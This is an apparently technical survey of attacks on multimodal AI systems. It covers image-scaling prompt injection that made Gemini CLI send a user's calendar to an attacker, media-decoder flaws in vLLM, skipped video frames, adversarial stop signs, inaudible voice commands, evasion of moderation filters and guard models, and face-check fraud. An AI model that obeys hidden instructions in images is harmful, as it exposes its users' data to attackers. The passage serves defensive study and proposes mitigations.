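Newer models often accept pictures of many sizes, but the services around them may still shrink large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack that exploits this. The picture looked harmless at full size, but shrinking it revealed legible instructions, which the assistant followed as if the user had typed them. The attack worked on several interfaces to Google's Gemini, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, a service that runs AI agents. The researchers first identified each product's scaling method from how it distorted test patterns such as checkerboards and slanted edges.

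Their most damaging demonstration used Gemini CLI, a program for running Gemini from a command line, and Zapier, a service that connects it to other applications. When a user uploaded a picture, the hidden text made the model send the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address. The program showed no preview and asked for no confirmation, because the default configuration for Zapier marked all its actions as trusted.

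Google told The Register, a technology news site, that this was not a vulnerability in Gemini CLI's default configuration, because a user must first override a setting and declare the input trusted. It promised a more explicit warning. Both companies can be right about whose default was at fault, but someone who followed the usual instructions for connecting Zapier was still exposed.

Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, and that they show users exactly what the model receives. A limit removes the mismatch between what the user sees and what the model receives, with some inconvenience to people with large photographs. A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and nobody does when an agent fetches pictures from the web by itself. The company also recommends that text in a picture should not be able to start a sensitive action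 without the user's explicit consent. It considers this its strongest recommendation, which seems right. Requiring consent would also protect against hidden text that arrives in some other way.

The company gave demonstrations but no success rates, and later measurements differ widely. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan (2025) claims an 84.5% success rate for an attack that revises its picture after each response from the target, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a high success rate only when pictures were shrunk to a very small size. They used an image generator to work text into busy textures such as leaves and woven cloth, then tested 300 pictures on four commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the text after the picture was shrunk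 but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The average success rate was 59% at 64 by 64 pixels, 18% at 128, 7% at 224 and 6% at 336.

Zhao and colleagues chose 64 pixels as a stress test and do not claim that deployed models work at that size, so their attack matters mainly to systems that analyse thumbnails. But the 6% figure is not an upper limit for scaling attacks at ordinary sizes, because Zhao and colleagues, unlike Trail of Bits, did not tailor their pictures to any product's scaling method.

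Agents that read the hidden text usually did not act on it. On a test web page, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and took a harmful action in 4% (12 of 300). With pictures from a baseline method, it took a harmful action in 7 cases. GPT-4o did so in 11 cases with the attack's pictures and 5 with the baseline's. We can conclude little from such small counts except that the attack rarely took control of the agent.

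Area scaling barely changed the success rate of this attack, which was 67% with it and 68% without in a separate test on an open model. This is probably because the text is part of the broad pattern of light and dark, which averaging preserves, rather than in a few pixels, which averaging would dilute. A defense that works against Xiao's attack can therefore fail against this one. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector that compares the full picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full picture. The detector cut the attack success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% when the attacker had adapted to it. It rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%, which would mean many wrongly rejected pictures on a busy service. It also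 has to examine ten versions of every upload.

### Skipped frames

The video service described earlier samples only one frame in 30. If it always takes the first frame of each second, an uploader who knows this can put nearly a second of forbidden material in the next 29 frames, which the model never receives. The uploader can also replace only the frames that the model receives, although viewers would probably notice a flicker every second.

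Many video models sample even more thinly because they take a fixed number of frames, such as 8, 16 or 32, from a video of any length. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) give the example of a two-minute video with 3,600 frames. Sixteen evenly spaced samples are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second clip can fit between two of them. They inserted four-second clips of violence, crime or pornography at random points in ordinary videos and asked five open models whether the videos contained such material. Each model answered no for between 93% and 100% of the videos.

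Skipped frames can't explain all of this. With samples eight seconds apart, a randomly placed four-second clip should contain one of them about half the time, so the models must often have received a frame from the clip and still answered no. In further tests, Cao and colleagues put the harmful clip into every frame so that sampling could not miss it. The models failed to mention a small clip in the corner, filling 4% of the picture, in 71% to 99% of videos. They failed to mention a half-transparent clip laid over the whole picture in 76% to 100%.

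Cao and colleagues blame two later steps. First, many models merge neighbouring parts of each frame to reduce computation, for example from a grid of 14 by 14 tokens to 7 by 7, which blurs small details. Second, the language model gives too little weight to the visual information that remains. As evidence, they found that one model's vision component recognised the harmful clips much better alone than the complete model did. However, the models were fairly small, and a model biased towards answering no would also score badly on this test. The results are a reason for caution about using such models as filters, but they don't measure how often commercial services fail.

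Choosing frames more cleverly may not be enough, since one of the five models selected key frames instead of evenly spaced ones and still missed at least 95% of the inserted clips. Cao and colleagues suggest passing some randomly chosen frames to a separate image model, which keeps more detail but takes more computation. Random timing also prevents the uploader from being sure which moments will be skipped. If a service picks a random frame from each second, a half-second clip has roughly an even chance of being sampled. Ten such clips in one video would all escape sampling less than 1% of the time, though the model would still have to recognise any that were sampled.

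Resampling audio has a similar weakness. Software that reduces a recording from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second may keep only one sample in three. Unless it filters out high frequencies first, a 15-kilohertz whine, which many adults cannot hear, becomes an audible 1-kilohertz tone in the version the model receives. Standard converters include this filter, but a custom one may not. The Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) listed audio transformations among the processing steps that could carry hidden instructions.

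### Flaws in decoders

A decoder may have to read a file that an attacker built to break it. Formats such as WebP, JPEG 2000 and MP4 are complicated, and many fast decoders are written in C or C++, which do not automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. A malformed file can make the decoder reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. If the extra data overwrites values that control what the program does next, the attacker can run commands on the machine. Services add to the risk by decoding files automatically, usually before anyone has looked at them.

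In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw of this kind in libwebp, its library for WebP images, and said that attackers were already exploiting it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-4863 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Other software, including browsers, chat applications and imaging libraries such as Pillow, contained the same code, so each needed its own update.

AI serving software inherits these problems. CVE-2026-22778 combined two weaknesses in how vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models on servers, handled media. According to MITRE's official record, *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), an invalid picture made Pillow produce an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM sent the message back to whoever had submitted the picture. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make overwriting attacks unreliable,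 but the leaked address reduced the number of places an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight. The other weakness was an overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM used through the libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, an attacker could send a link to a malicious video, which the server would automatically fetch and decode, and then run commands on the server without logging in.

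The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but it did not affect every vLLM server. GitLab's advisory database entry, *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), limits it to servers running a video model on versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Requiring an access key did not protect those servers, because one route processed the input before checking the key. The MITRE record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation. CISA made that assessment the day after the flaw became public, so it is little evidence of whether attackers exploited the flaw later.

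Improving the model could not have prevented this attack, because it succeeds before the model receives anything. But the decoder is ordinary code, so it can be patched. Evtimov and colleagues found software updates hard to apply to machine-learning models, whereas version 0.14.1 of vLLM removed this flaw. Finding every copy of the code may be harder, since the official record lists eight separate Red Hat updates for products that include vLLM. Operators can limit the damage from the next flaw by decoding files in an isolated process with no passwords or network access, and by switching off formats they don't need. They should also keep internal error details out of replies to users.

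### Using up memory and time

A small file can need a lot of memory once decoded. A high-definition frame takes about 6.2 megabytes, however well it was compressed. vLLM normally takes 32 frames from a video, which at that size need about 200 megabytes. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an input route in vLLM that accepted a video as a series of separate JPEG pictures and ignored the limit. Ten thousand high-definition frames would need 62 gigabytes, enough to crash many servers. The entry lists versions from 0.7.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0 as affected and rates the flaw 6.5 (medium severity). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) describes the same flaw but rates it 7.5, on the assumption that the attacker needs no account.

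An attacker can also make the model itself use more energy or time. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for inputs that maximized either one in neural networks, and reported increases by factors of 10 to 200. The large increases were in language models. An image classifier does nearly the same amount of computation for every picture, so an attacker gains little by targeting one this way.

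Adversarial images can have a larger effect on multimodal models that write text, because these models keep writing until they produce a token that marks the end, and longer answers take more time and energy. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024), Gao, Bai and colleagues used the gradient to find small perturbations that delayed this token. The answers of the open models they tested became about eight times as long. They had access to the models' parameters, and a maximum answer length would cap the time and energy used.

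A service can defend against all these inputs by limiting picture dimensions, video length, number of frames, processing time and length of answer. It should check dimensions before it decodes the whole file and apply each limit on every route, which vLLM failed to do. Limiting the number of frames protects the server's memory, but it also leaves gaps that attackers can use. Thirty-two frames from a ten-minute video are about 19 seconds apart, so a long clip between them can go unexamined. To avoid both problems, an operator can split long videos into short segments and check each one, which takes more computation as videos get longer, or refuse videos that are too long to check properly.

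## Attacks through cameras and microphones

Most of the attacks described so far need exact control over pixel values or audio samples, which attackers lack when they have to go through a camera or microphone. Some attacks work without that control, including a few against cars and voice assistants sold to the public. However, high success rates on research models have poorly predicted which attacks work on commercial products.

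### Why a change computed on a file fails

An adversarial perturbation can lose much of its effect when the image is printed and photographed. Gradient attacks set every pixel separately, so much of their effect can lie in fine patterns, such as one pixel made eight steps brighter and the next made eight steps darker. If the camera is far enough from the print, both spots fall on the same sensor pixel and the two changes cancel out. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list further obstacles to attacking road signs. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras may not register very small changes, and distance, angle and lighting vary as a car approaches. The attacker is also limited to altering the sign, whereas a digital attack can change the background too.

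Rooms also distort sound, which reaches a microphone both directly and after bouncing off walls and furniture. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at the usual 16,000 per second. The microphone records several overlapping copies of the attack, shifted in time. Small loudspeakers weaken low frequencies, microphones filter out high ones, and other people may be talking. These effects probably explain why the hidden sentences that Carlini and Wagner added to recordings stopped working when a loudspeaker played them.

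### Optimising over many conditions

An attacker cannot predict the exact conditions, but can simulate many of them and look for one change that works in most. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation. The attacker searches for the altered picture x′ that maximises

Eₜ[ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

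Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and t is one simulated condition, such as turning the picture by ten degrees and darkening it. T is the range of conditions, including how often each occurs, and Eₜ is the average over them. P(c | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class c when it receives x′ under condition t. d measures how different x′ and x look under the same condition, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises a visible difference.

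The software cannot try every condition, so at each step it samples some at random, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average. A fine pattern that cancels out in most conditions adds little to that average, so the search favours patterns that work in many conditions. The method also works for solid objects. From any one viewpoint, each simulated pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so the attacker can trace the gradient back to those colours.

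Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a standard photograph classifier whose parameters they had. They altered 1,000 images, each towards a wrong class chosen at random, and simulated rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes in size and brightness, and noise. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class in 96.4% of the simulated views. For ten simulated 3D objects that could face in any direction, the average was 83.4%, though it was much lower for some combinations of object and target class. They then added printing errors to the simulation, 3D-printed two of the objects in colour, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and labelled it correctly in ten.

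One object can therefore fool a classifier from most directions, but there is no guarantee that it will work outside the simulated conditions. For the printed objects, the greatest simulated camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. A car that first detects a sign at 50 metres and last sees it at five covers a tenfold range. An attacker can widen T, but a change that has to work in more conditions generally has to be larger, and so is easier for people to notice.

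### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested an attack on a real stop sign outdoors. They optimised the changes to the sign over real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, as well as simulated ones. They penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce and confined the changes to patches that resembled graffiti or street art. With black and white stickers on the sign, a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 test pictures taken from fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a camera in a car driving towards it. Stickers in the form of graffiti lettering succeeded in two thirds of the fixed-position pictures.

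The experiment's conditions favored the attacker. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, knew its parameters and cropped every picture by hand to show little except the sign. With less exact automatic crops, the classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" about 70% of the time, although it still gave some wrong label 90% of the time.

A car's camera captures whole scenes, so the car needs a detector to find the objects in them and label them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two popular detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that this was because detectors rarely draw a box exactly around an object, so the pattern has to work at many positions and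 sizes within the box. The sticker study had avoided this difficulty by cropping the signs by hand.

Their title included the word "currently", and two months later *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) fooled the same two detectors, including with physical objects, though only by making large changes.

### Tests on commercial cars

None of this work established whether the signs would fool a car on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, but one car is little evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They used four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from the 15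 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from the cars using three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. These were RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods called SIB and FTE. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because nobody had released the code. They computed each attack on two surrogate models and tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and car function, driving each car past each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

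Only two of the 30 combinations succeeded, or 6.7%. The original studies had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

| Attack | Transfer to research models, original study | Combinations that fooled a car | Frames in which a known model missed the sign | Estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 19% | 1 of 10 | 57% | 7% |
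| SIB | 46% | 1 of 10 | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 90% | 0 of 10 | 48% | 5% |

The last two columns come from separate outdoor tests by Wang and colleagues on research models whose parameters they knew. The large drop between the columns results from a feature they found in three of the four cars they tested, which store a detected sign until they pass its location. When the researchers showed a sign to each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, these three cars still registered the sign every time. An attacker therefore has to hide the sign throughout the approach. FTE, for example, hid the sign in 89% of frames within five metres, but in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would have detected and stored it.

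If the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is xᵐ. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one success, so the earlier formula for repeated attempts applies. With five chances and an x of 50%, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and inventing one succeeds 97% of the time. Both figures assume the chances are independent. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to SIB attacks on research models with unknown parameters and estimated a 12% chance of hiding a sign and a 64% chance of inventing one. They did not try the more promising attack, inventing a sign, on the cars.

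Memory explains only part of the cars' resistance. The one car that did not remember signs still resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car the attacks fooled did remember them. The surrogates may have been too different from the cars' own models. The low test speed also helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at five miles per hour but less than four seconds at 30, so the slower car has many more chances to detect the sign.

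The results also cover less of the market than Wang and colleagues suggest. They estimate that their tests apply to at least 33% of cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but this figure counts every car from five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that every model from a brand uses the same system. They also measured only what the car displayed to the driver, not whether it would brake or fail to brake as a result. They informed all four manufacturers and, as part of that process, agreed not to say which cars were which.

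### Commands in speech and music

The simplest attack on a voice assistant is to play a spoken command through a loudspeaker. In January 2017, a US television presenter quoted a child's request to Amazon's Alexa for a dollhouse, and the broadcast set off orders on viewers' own devices. The microphone and speech recogniser worked correctly, but the assistant accepted commands from any voice, including one on television. The attack works from anywhere the device can pick up the sound, and a more powerful loudspeaker or an open window extends the range. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone in the room can hear the command.

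CommanderSong, a 2018 attack, hid commands in music. Its developers adjusted songs until Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed them as commands, while listeners noticed at most some distortion. The recognition model is the component that fails here. To make the songs work over the air, the developers added random noise during the optimisation to simulate the distortion that loudspeakers and recording devices cause. This follows the same idea as expectation over transformation, with a much simpler set of conditions. They played the songs only about 1.5 metres from the recording device, but an attacker could put a song online and let other people play it near their own devices. Knowing Kaldi's parameters made the attack much easier, though a 2020 study, Devil's Whisper, extended physical attacks of this kind to commercial devices.

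Recent results on newer models do not settle how well hidden commands work when played aloud in a room. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, attacked models that process sound directly instead of transcribing it first. They used expectation over transformation to make one recording work with many different user requests, not in many different rooms. They also made the added sound resemble echo so that people would not notice it, but this does not show that the attack would still work after real echo distorts the recording. They sent audio files straight to the models and tested no phones or smart speakers, so their high success rates do not apply to sound played across a room.

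### Ultrasound and light

Some attacks make the microphone produce a signal for a command that nobody in the room can hear. *DolphinAttack* (2017) describes how to do this with ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kilohertz. The attacker uses the voice recording to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier. If m(t) is the voice and f the carrier's frequency, the transmitted sound is

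s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

An ideal microphone would pass this signal on unchanged, and the low-pass filter behind it would remove everything above the range of speech. Real microphones and amplifiers distort slightly, so their output is closer to A·s + B·s², where A and B are constants and B is small. Squaring s produces new frequencies, including B·m(t), a copy of the voice at its normal pitch. For example, a one-kilohertz voice tone on a 30-kilohertz carrier consists of tones at 29, 30 and 31 kilohertz, and the distortion adds a tone at the one-kilohertz difference between neighbours. The filter then removes the ultrasound and keeps the voice. Filtering prevents the resampling flaw described earlier but not this attack, because the distortion creates the audible-range signal before the filter. The speech recogniser receives something close to a normal recorded command and transcribes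 it correctly.

The attack worked on Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives its maximum range as about 175 centimetres. In a separate study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), an attack succeeded 100% of the time on an Android phone at three metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at two metres.

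Attackers cannot extend the range just by turning up the volume, because loudspeakers distort sound too, and at high power this distortion makes the command audible. Later researchers split the signal among several ultrasonic speakers so that none of them produced recognisable speech on its own. Their attack worked on Alexa and Google Now from up to 7.6 metres away. All these results are for devices from several years ago, and manufacturers can reduce the risk by choosing microphones that respond less to ultrasound. The attack also needs special equipment nearby. Online videos are poorly suited to delivering it because ordinary audio files store 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second and so cannot contain frequencies above 22 or 24 kilohertz.

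Light can reach much further. The Light Commands attack, announced in 2019, points a laser at a microphone's opening and varies the beam's brightness in the pattern of a spoken command. The tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to the changing light as if it were sound, so the flaw is again in the microphone rather than the speech recogniser. The researchers controlled devices from up to 110 metres away, and through a window from a neighbouring building. They needed a clear line of sight and careful aim. They proposed a cover that blocks light but lets sound through, and a check that several of the device's microphones pick up the same command, since a narrow beam usually hits only one.

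### When physical attacks are reliable enough to matter

An average over many products can hide a serious weakness in one of them. The 6.7% success rate on cars is an average over five functions, but on one car's stop-sign function, two of the six attacks worked, each in all three runs. Testing a full set of signs took Wang and colleagues a little over two hours per car, so someone who rented the vulnerable model could find a working sign in an afternoon and use it against other cars of that model. Three runs are too few to show that a sign works nearly every time, though, because one that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time.

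Physical attacks are more reliable when conditions vary little. An attack on a camera fixed above a door or a smart speaker on a shelf has to work over a much narrower range of distances and angles than an attack on a moving car. Retrying also helps an attacker who needs a voice assistant to carry out a command only once, but not one who has to keep a car from recognizing a sign throughout its approach.

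The damage depends on what the system does with a false reading. If a voice assistant unlocks a door after a single command, an attacker with a laser can open it. If the assistant also asks for a spoken code, the attack works only if the attacker knows the code. An attacker can also cover or remove a stop sign, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and affects every car. Adversarial stickers are more useful than this mainly when the attacker needs human drivers to still see an ordinary sign.

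## Attacks on content moderation and identity checks

A content filter decides whether to allow or block an upload, and an identity check decides whether a face or voice matches the one on record. Both usually decide by comparing a score with a threshold. For example, a filter might rate each picture from 0 to 1 for sexual content and block everything above 0.8. An attacker might lower the score of forbidden material to get it accepted, or raise the score of harmless material to get it rejected, which can hurt a rival or make a service unpleasant to use.

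Changing the filter's threshold only trades missed violations for wrongly blocked uploads, or the reverse. The choice is especially hard when few uploads break the rules. Suppose 1,000 uploads in a million do, and the filter catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then removes 950 forbidden uploads and 9,990 permitted ones. Most operators would raise the threshold to block fewer permitted uploads, which makes it easier for an altered picture to get through.

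### Getting forbidden material accepted

Advertisers of pornography have altered pictures to get them past filters. To find such pictures, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected 4,042,698 pictures in 2018 from two Chinese platforms that ban pornography. About 3.8 million came from the 63 most active forums on Baidu Tieba, a discussion site, and the rest from comments under popular accounts' posts on Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Their software repeatedly checked the newest posts on Tieba because pornographic pictures often didn't stay up for long.

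These pictures are hard to find automatically because their makers designed them to evade detection. Yuan and colleagues relied on the fact that advertisers must include contact details and enough nudity to attract customers. Their program kept only pictures that contained text or a QR code. It then located the people in each picture and judged them separately, so that clutter elsewhere could not hide them. Finally, it ran the remaining pictures through four existing detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and counted those that at least one missed.

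This left 4,353 pictures, or about one in 930. Most of the alterations were crude, and viewers could easily see the tampering. Visual noise appeared in 48.9% of the pictures, objects covering part of the image in 34.8%, rotation in 24.9% and blurring in 19.0%. Changes of colour, added textures and transparency each appeared in fewer than 4%. Many pictures combined several of these alterations.

Of the altered pictures, 35.6% got past all four detectors, and each detector alone caught between 28.5% and 39.7%. These figures understate how well the detectors worked, because the study left out every picture that all four had caught. The total of 4,353 is approximate. When Yuan and colleagues tested their program, 91% of the pictures it flagged were genuine cases, but genuine cases made up half of the test set, compared with only a tiny share of what people post.

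The advertisers reused their successful pictures heavily. On Tieba, 251 accounts posted one picture 4,171 times. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of a single original. A platform could stop exact reposts by keeping a list of files it has already removed, but catching the variants would require a looser comparison. Platforms can also close accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had closed 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts in the study, whereas 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

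Yuan and colleagues also searched for pictures that had passed all four detectors with barely visible changes, which would have suggested that someone had computed a perturbation, but found none. Their program could probably have recognised such pictures, as it caught 196 of 200 that they computed themselves against one of the detectors, an open model from Yahoo. The advertisers had little reason to compute perturbations when crude changes worked so often. This evidence covers only two Chinese platforms in 2018, and attackers elsewhere may behave differently. A smaller check of 80,000 pictures on Twitter found only six altered advertisements of any kind, perhaps because Twitter's looser rules on pornography gave advertisers less need to hide.

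Current filters can still fail completely. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) disguised 100 sexual pictures and tested them on six commercial moderation services and nine multimodal models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the 15 systems flagged any of the disguised pictures, although all of them flagged every picture without the disguise.

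### Copyright matching

Copyright filters check whether an upload matches anything in a library of protected works. They usually reduce each recording to a fingerprint, a compact set of features such as the strongest frequencies at each moment, and report a match when enough features agree. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) gives several reasons why these filters are easy to attack. People upload files directly, so an attacker's changes don't have to survive a loudspeaker and microphone. Most uploads match nothing in the library, so operators have to require strong evidence of a match to avoid blocking many innocent users. Protected and unprotected works can also have very similar features, which makes them hard to tell apart.

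Researchers built a small neural network that imitates the published method behind Shazam, an app that identifies songs. They used it as the surrogate in a transfer attack, altering 30-second excerpts from two hit songs with the network's gradient and then trying them on commercial systems whose workings were secret. The altered excerpts got past AudioTag, a music recognition service, and YouTube's Content ID, which lets copyright owners block uploads that use their work or earn money from them, though Content ID took larger changes to fool. Two songs are too few for a success rate, and YouTube may have changed its system since, but the experiment showed that designing an audio fingerprint by hand, rather than having a neural network learn it, doesn't protect it from gradient attacks.

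Attackers may not need gradients to evade a fingerprint. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compared several audio matching methods and found that small, simple changes to a track defeated every method that identifies a particular recording. After one such change, two of these methods found the right track in only 1% and 6% of cases. A method that describes the general character of the sound still found it in 91% of cases, but in only 17% when the researchers added noise instead. Using this method for copyright claims would also be risky, since different recordings can sound much alike.

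The percentages are for published methods, not Content ID, so they don't show how often people escape YouTube's filter. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) says people frequently use simple changes like these on social networks to avoid copyright claims, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed. The changes can make the music sound slightly wrong, which would bother someone who wanted to listen to the song but probably not someone using it only as background for a short video.

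### Getting harmless material rejected

In some of their tests, Saadatpanah and colleagues made the altered excerpt's fingerprint resemble a second song's, because the result sounded more natural. The same method could in principle make an original recording falsely match someone else's work. They tested only evasion, but later researchers deliberately caused false alarms in another kind of filter.

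In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented in August 2026, Shi, Yin and colleagues attacked guard models, which screen users' requests before they reach an AI assistant. In their scenario, the attacker makes tiny changes to ordinary photographs, such as landscapes or pictures of pets, and posts them on public sites. A user downloads one and asks an assistant to remove the background. The guard model then classifies the request as unsafe, so the service refuses it and the user receives a nonsensical accusation.

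Since the attacker can't see the request in advance, an earlier method computed the change over a fixed set of sample requests. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, an open guard model from Meta, it succeeded 96.5% of the time on those samples but only 68.7% of the time on realistic new requests. Shi and colleagues kept the sample requests and added a second aim, so that their attack minimised

L = L₁ + λ · L₂

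L₁ is low when the guard model outputs "unsafe" for a sample request. L₂ is low when the image encoder's output for the harmless photograph resembles its outputs for a collection of truly unsafe pictures, and λ sets the weight of L₂. Like the encoder attacks described earlier, L₂ doesn't depend on the wording of the request. Success on new requests rose from 38% with one unsafe picture to 85% with 100, because a perturbation that imitates just one picture tends to copy its incidental details.

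The tests used four open guard models and photographs sampled from two public collections. For each photograph, a language model wrote ten realistic requests that the attack had not used. The table gives the share of these requests that the guard models wrongly rejected, with epsilon on the 0 to 255 scale. Where there are two figures, there is one for each collection.

| Guard model | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
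|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78% and 81% | 83% and 84% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 78% and 74% | 79% |
| Qwen-Guard | 81% and 78% | 86% and 83% |
| ShieldVLM | 70% and 73% | 76% and 77% |

The models rejected at most 0.4% of requests with unaltered photographs. Doubling epsilon raised the attack's success rate by only a few percentage points, so an attacker has little reason to risk a more visible change. Shi and colleagues call even the larger changes imperceptible, but they base this on sample pictures and a computed similarity score rather than on tests with viewers. Ordinary image processing offered limited protection, so the attack could still work after a website recompressed the photograph. At an epsilon of 8, JPEG compression reduced the success rate against Llama Guard from 78% to 71%, and smoothing reduced it to 61%.

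The attacker could also choose which offense a harmless photograph was flagged for. By using unsafe pictures of only one kind, Shi and colleagues got two of the guard models to put harmless photographs in a specific category, such as violent crime or sex-related crime, between 77% and 81% of the time. This may be more serious than a refusal. One refused request is a minor problem for most people, but a service that automatically closes accounts over suspected sex crimes could do an innocent user real harm.

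All these results assume white-box access. When Shi and colleagues tried each set of altered photographs on the other three guard models, only 0.7% to 3.7% of attempts succeeded. They think this could help a dishonest competitor disrupt another company's service without affecting its own. But it hinders most attackers, so the threat is greatest for services that use a public guard model unchanged. Shi and colleagues did not attack any commercial service.

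The damage also depends on how many people happen to use the altered photographs. If a service receives a million requests with pictures every day and wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, it makes 1,000 wrong rejections a day. If one request in 10,000 contains an altered photograph and the attack works 80% of the time, it adds 80 more, which the operator might not notice. The attack would do more harm if an altered picture became a popular meme, or if the attacker sent pictures to one person whose account they wanted closed. Someone who just wants a rival's post removed can often file false complaints instead.

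### Fooling an identity check

Face and voice recognition systems convert a picture or recording into a list of numbers and compare it with a list they stored when the person enrolled. A common measure of similarity is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. The value of s is close to 1 when the lists have nearly the same proportions, and the system declares a match when s is above a threshold. An impostor wants to raise s in a comparison with someone else's list. A person hiding from a watch list wants to lower s in a comparison with their own.

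An impostor can show a camera a mask, a printed photograph or a video on a screen, or play a recording to a microphone. The sensor works normally in these attacks, so software can look for signs of the trick, such as reflections from a screen or a face without depth. Many systems also require the person to blink or turn their head, which a printed photograph can't do.

Impostors can bypass the camera by using a modified phone or virtual camera software to feed synthetic video into the app. The video shows no sign that a screen was filmed, and the synthetic face can blink and turn on request. To stop this, the operator needs some assurance that the frames came from a real camera. Better face recognition alone cannot provide it, because the model may already be working correctly when it matches a good likeness to the right person.

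An attacker can compute a perturbation that makes a model confuse faces or voices that people would easily tell apart. The attacker can then print the perturbation and wear it in front of a camera, play it through a loudspeaker, or add it directly to a file.

Criminals can defeat an identity check without using adversarial perturbations. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal article about a $77 million fraud against a Chinese government tax office, which used face recognition to validate invoices for payment. The criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfake software to make the faces respond like live ones, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues do not say whether the criminals held a screen up to a camera or replaced the camera's signal.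 Software that detects screens would have helped only in the first case.

Raff and colleagues use the fraud to argue that most organisations can manage such risks through better procedures, without paying for models that resist attack. The tax office could have used something harder to imitate, such as fingerprints, which they say would have reduced the risk significantly. Better still, it could have registered people in person and given each of them a cryptographic key, a secret number that a device uses to sign documents.

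The key is the more convincing remedy, because criminals can't work it out from a stolen photograph. Fingerprints are less convincing for an online check, because the criminal may control the device that reads them. But people lose keys, and if the office replaced them after a remote face check, criminals could use their deepfakes to request a replacement. Still, Raff and colleagues are right that a more robust recognition model would have helped little here, because the model had matched the faces correctly.

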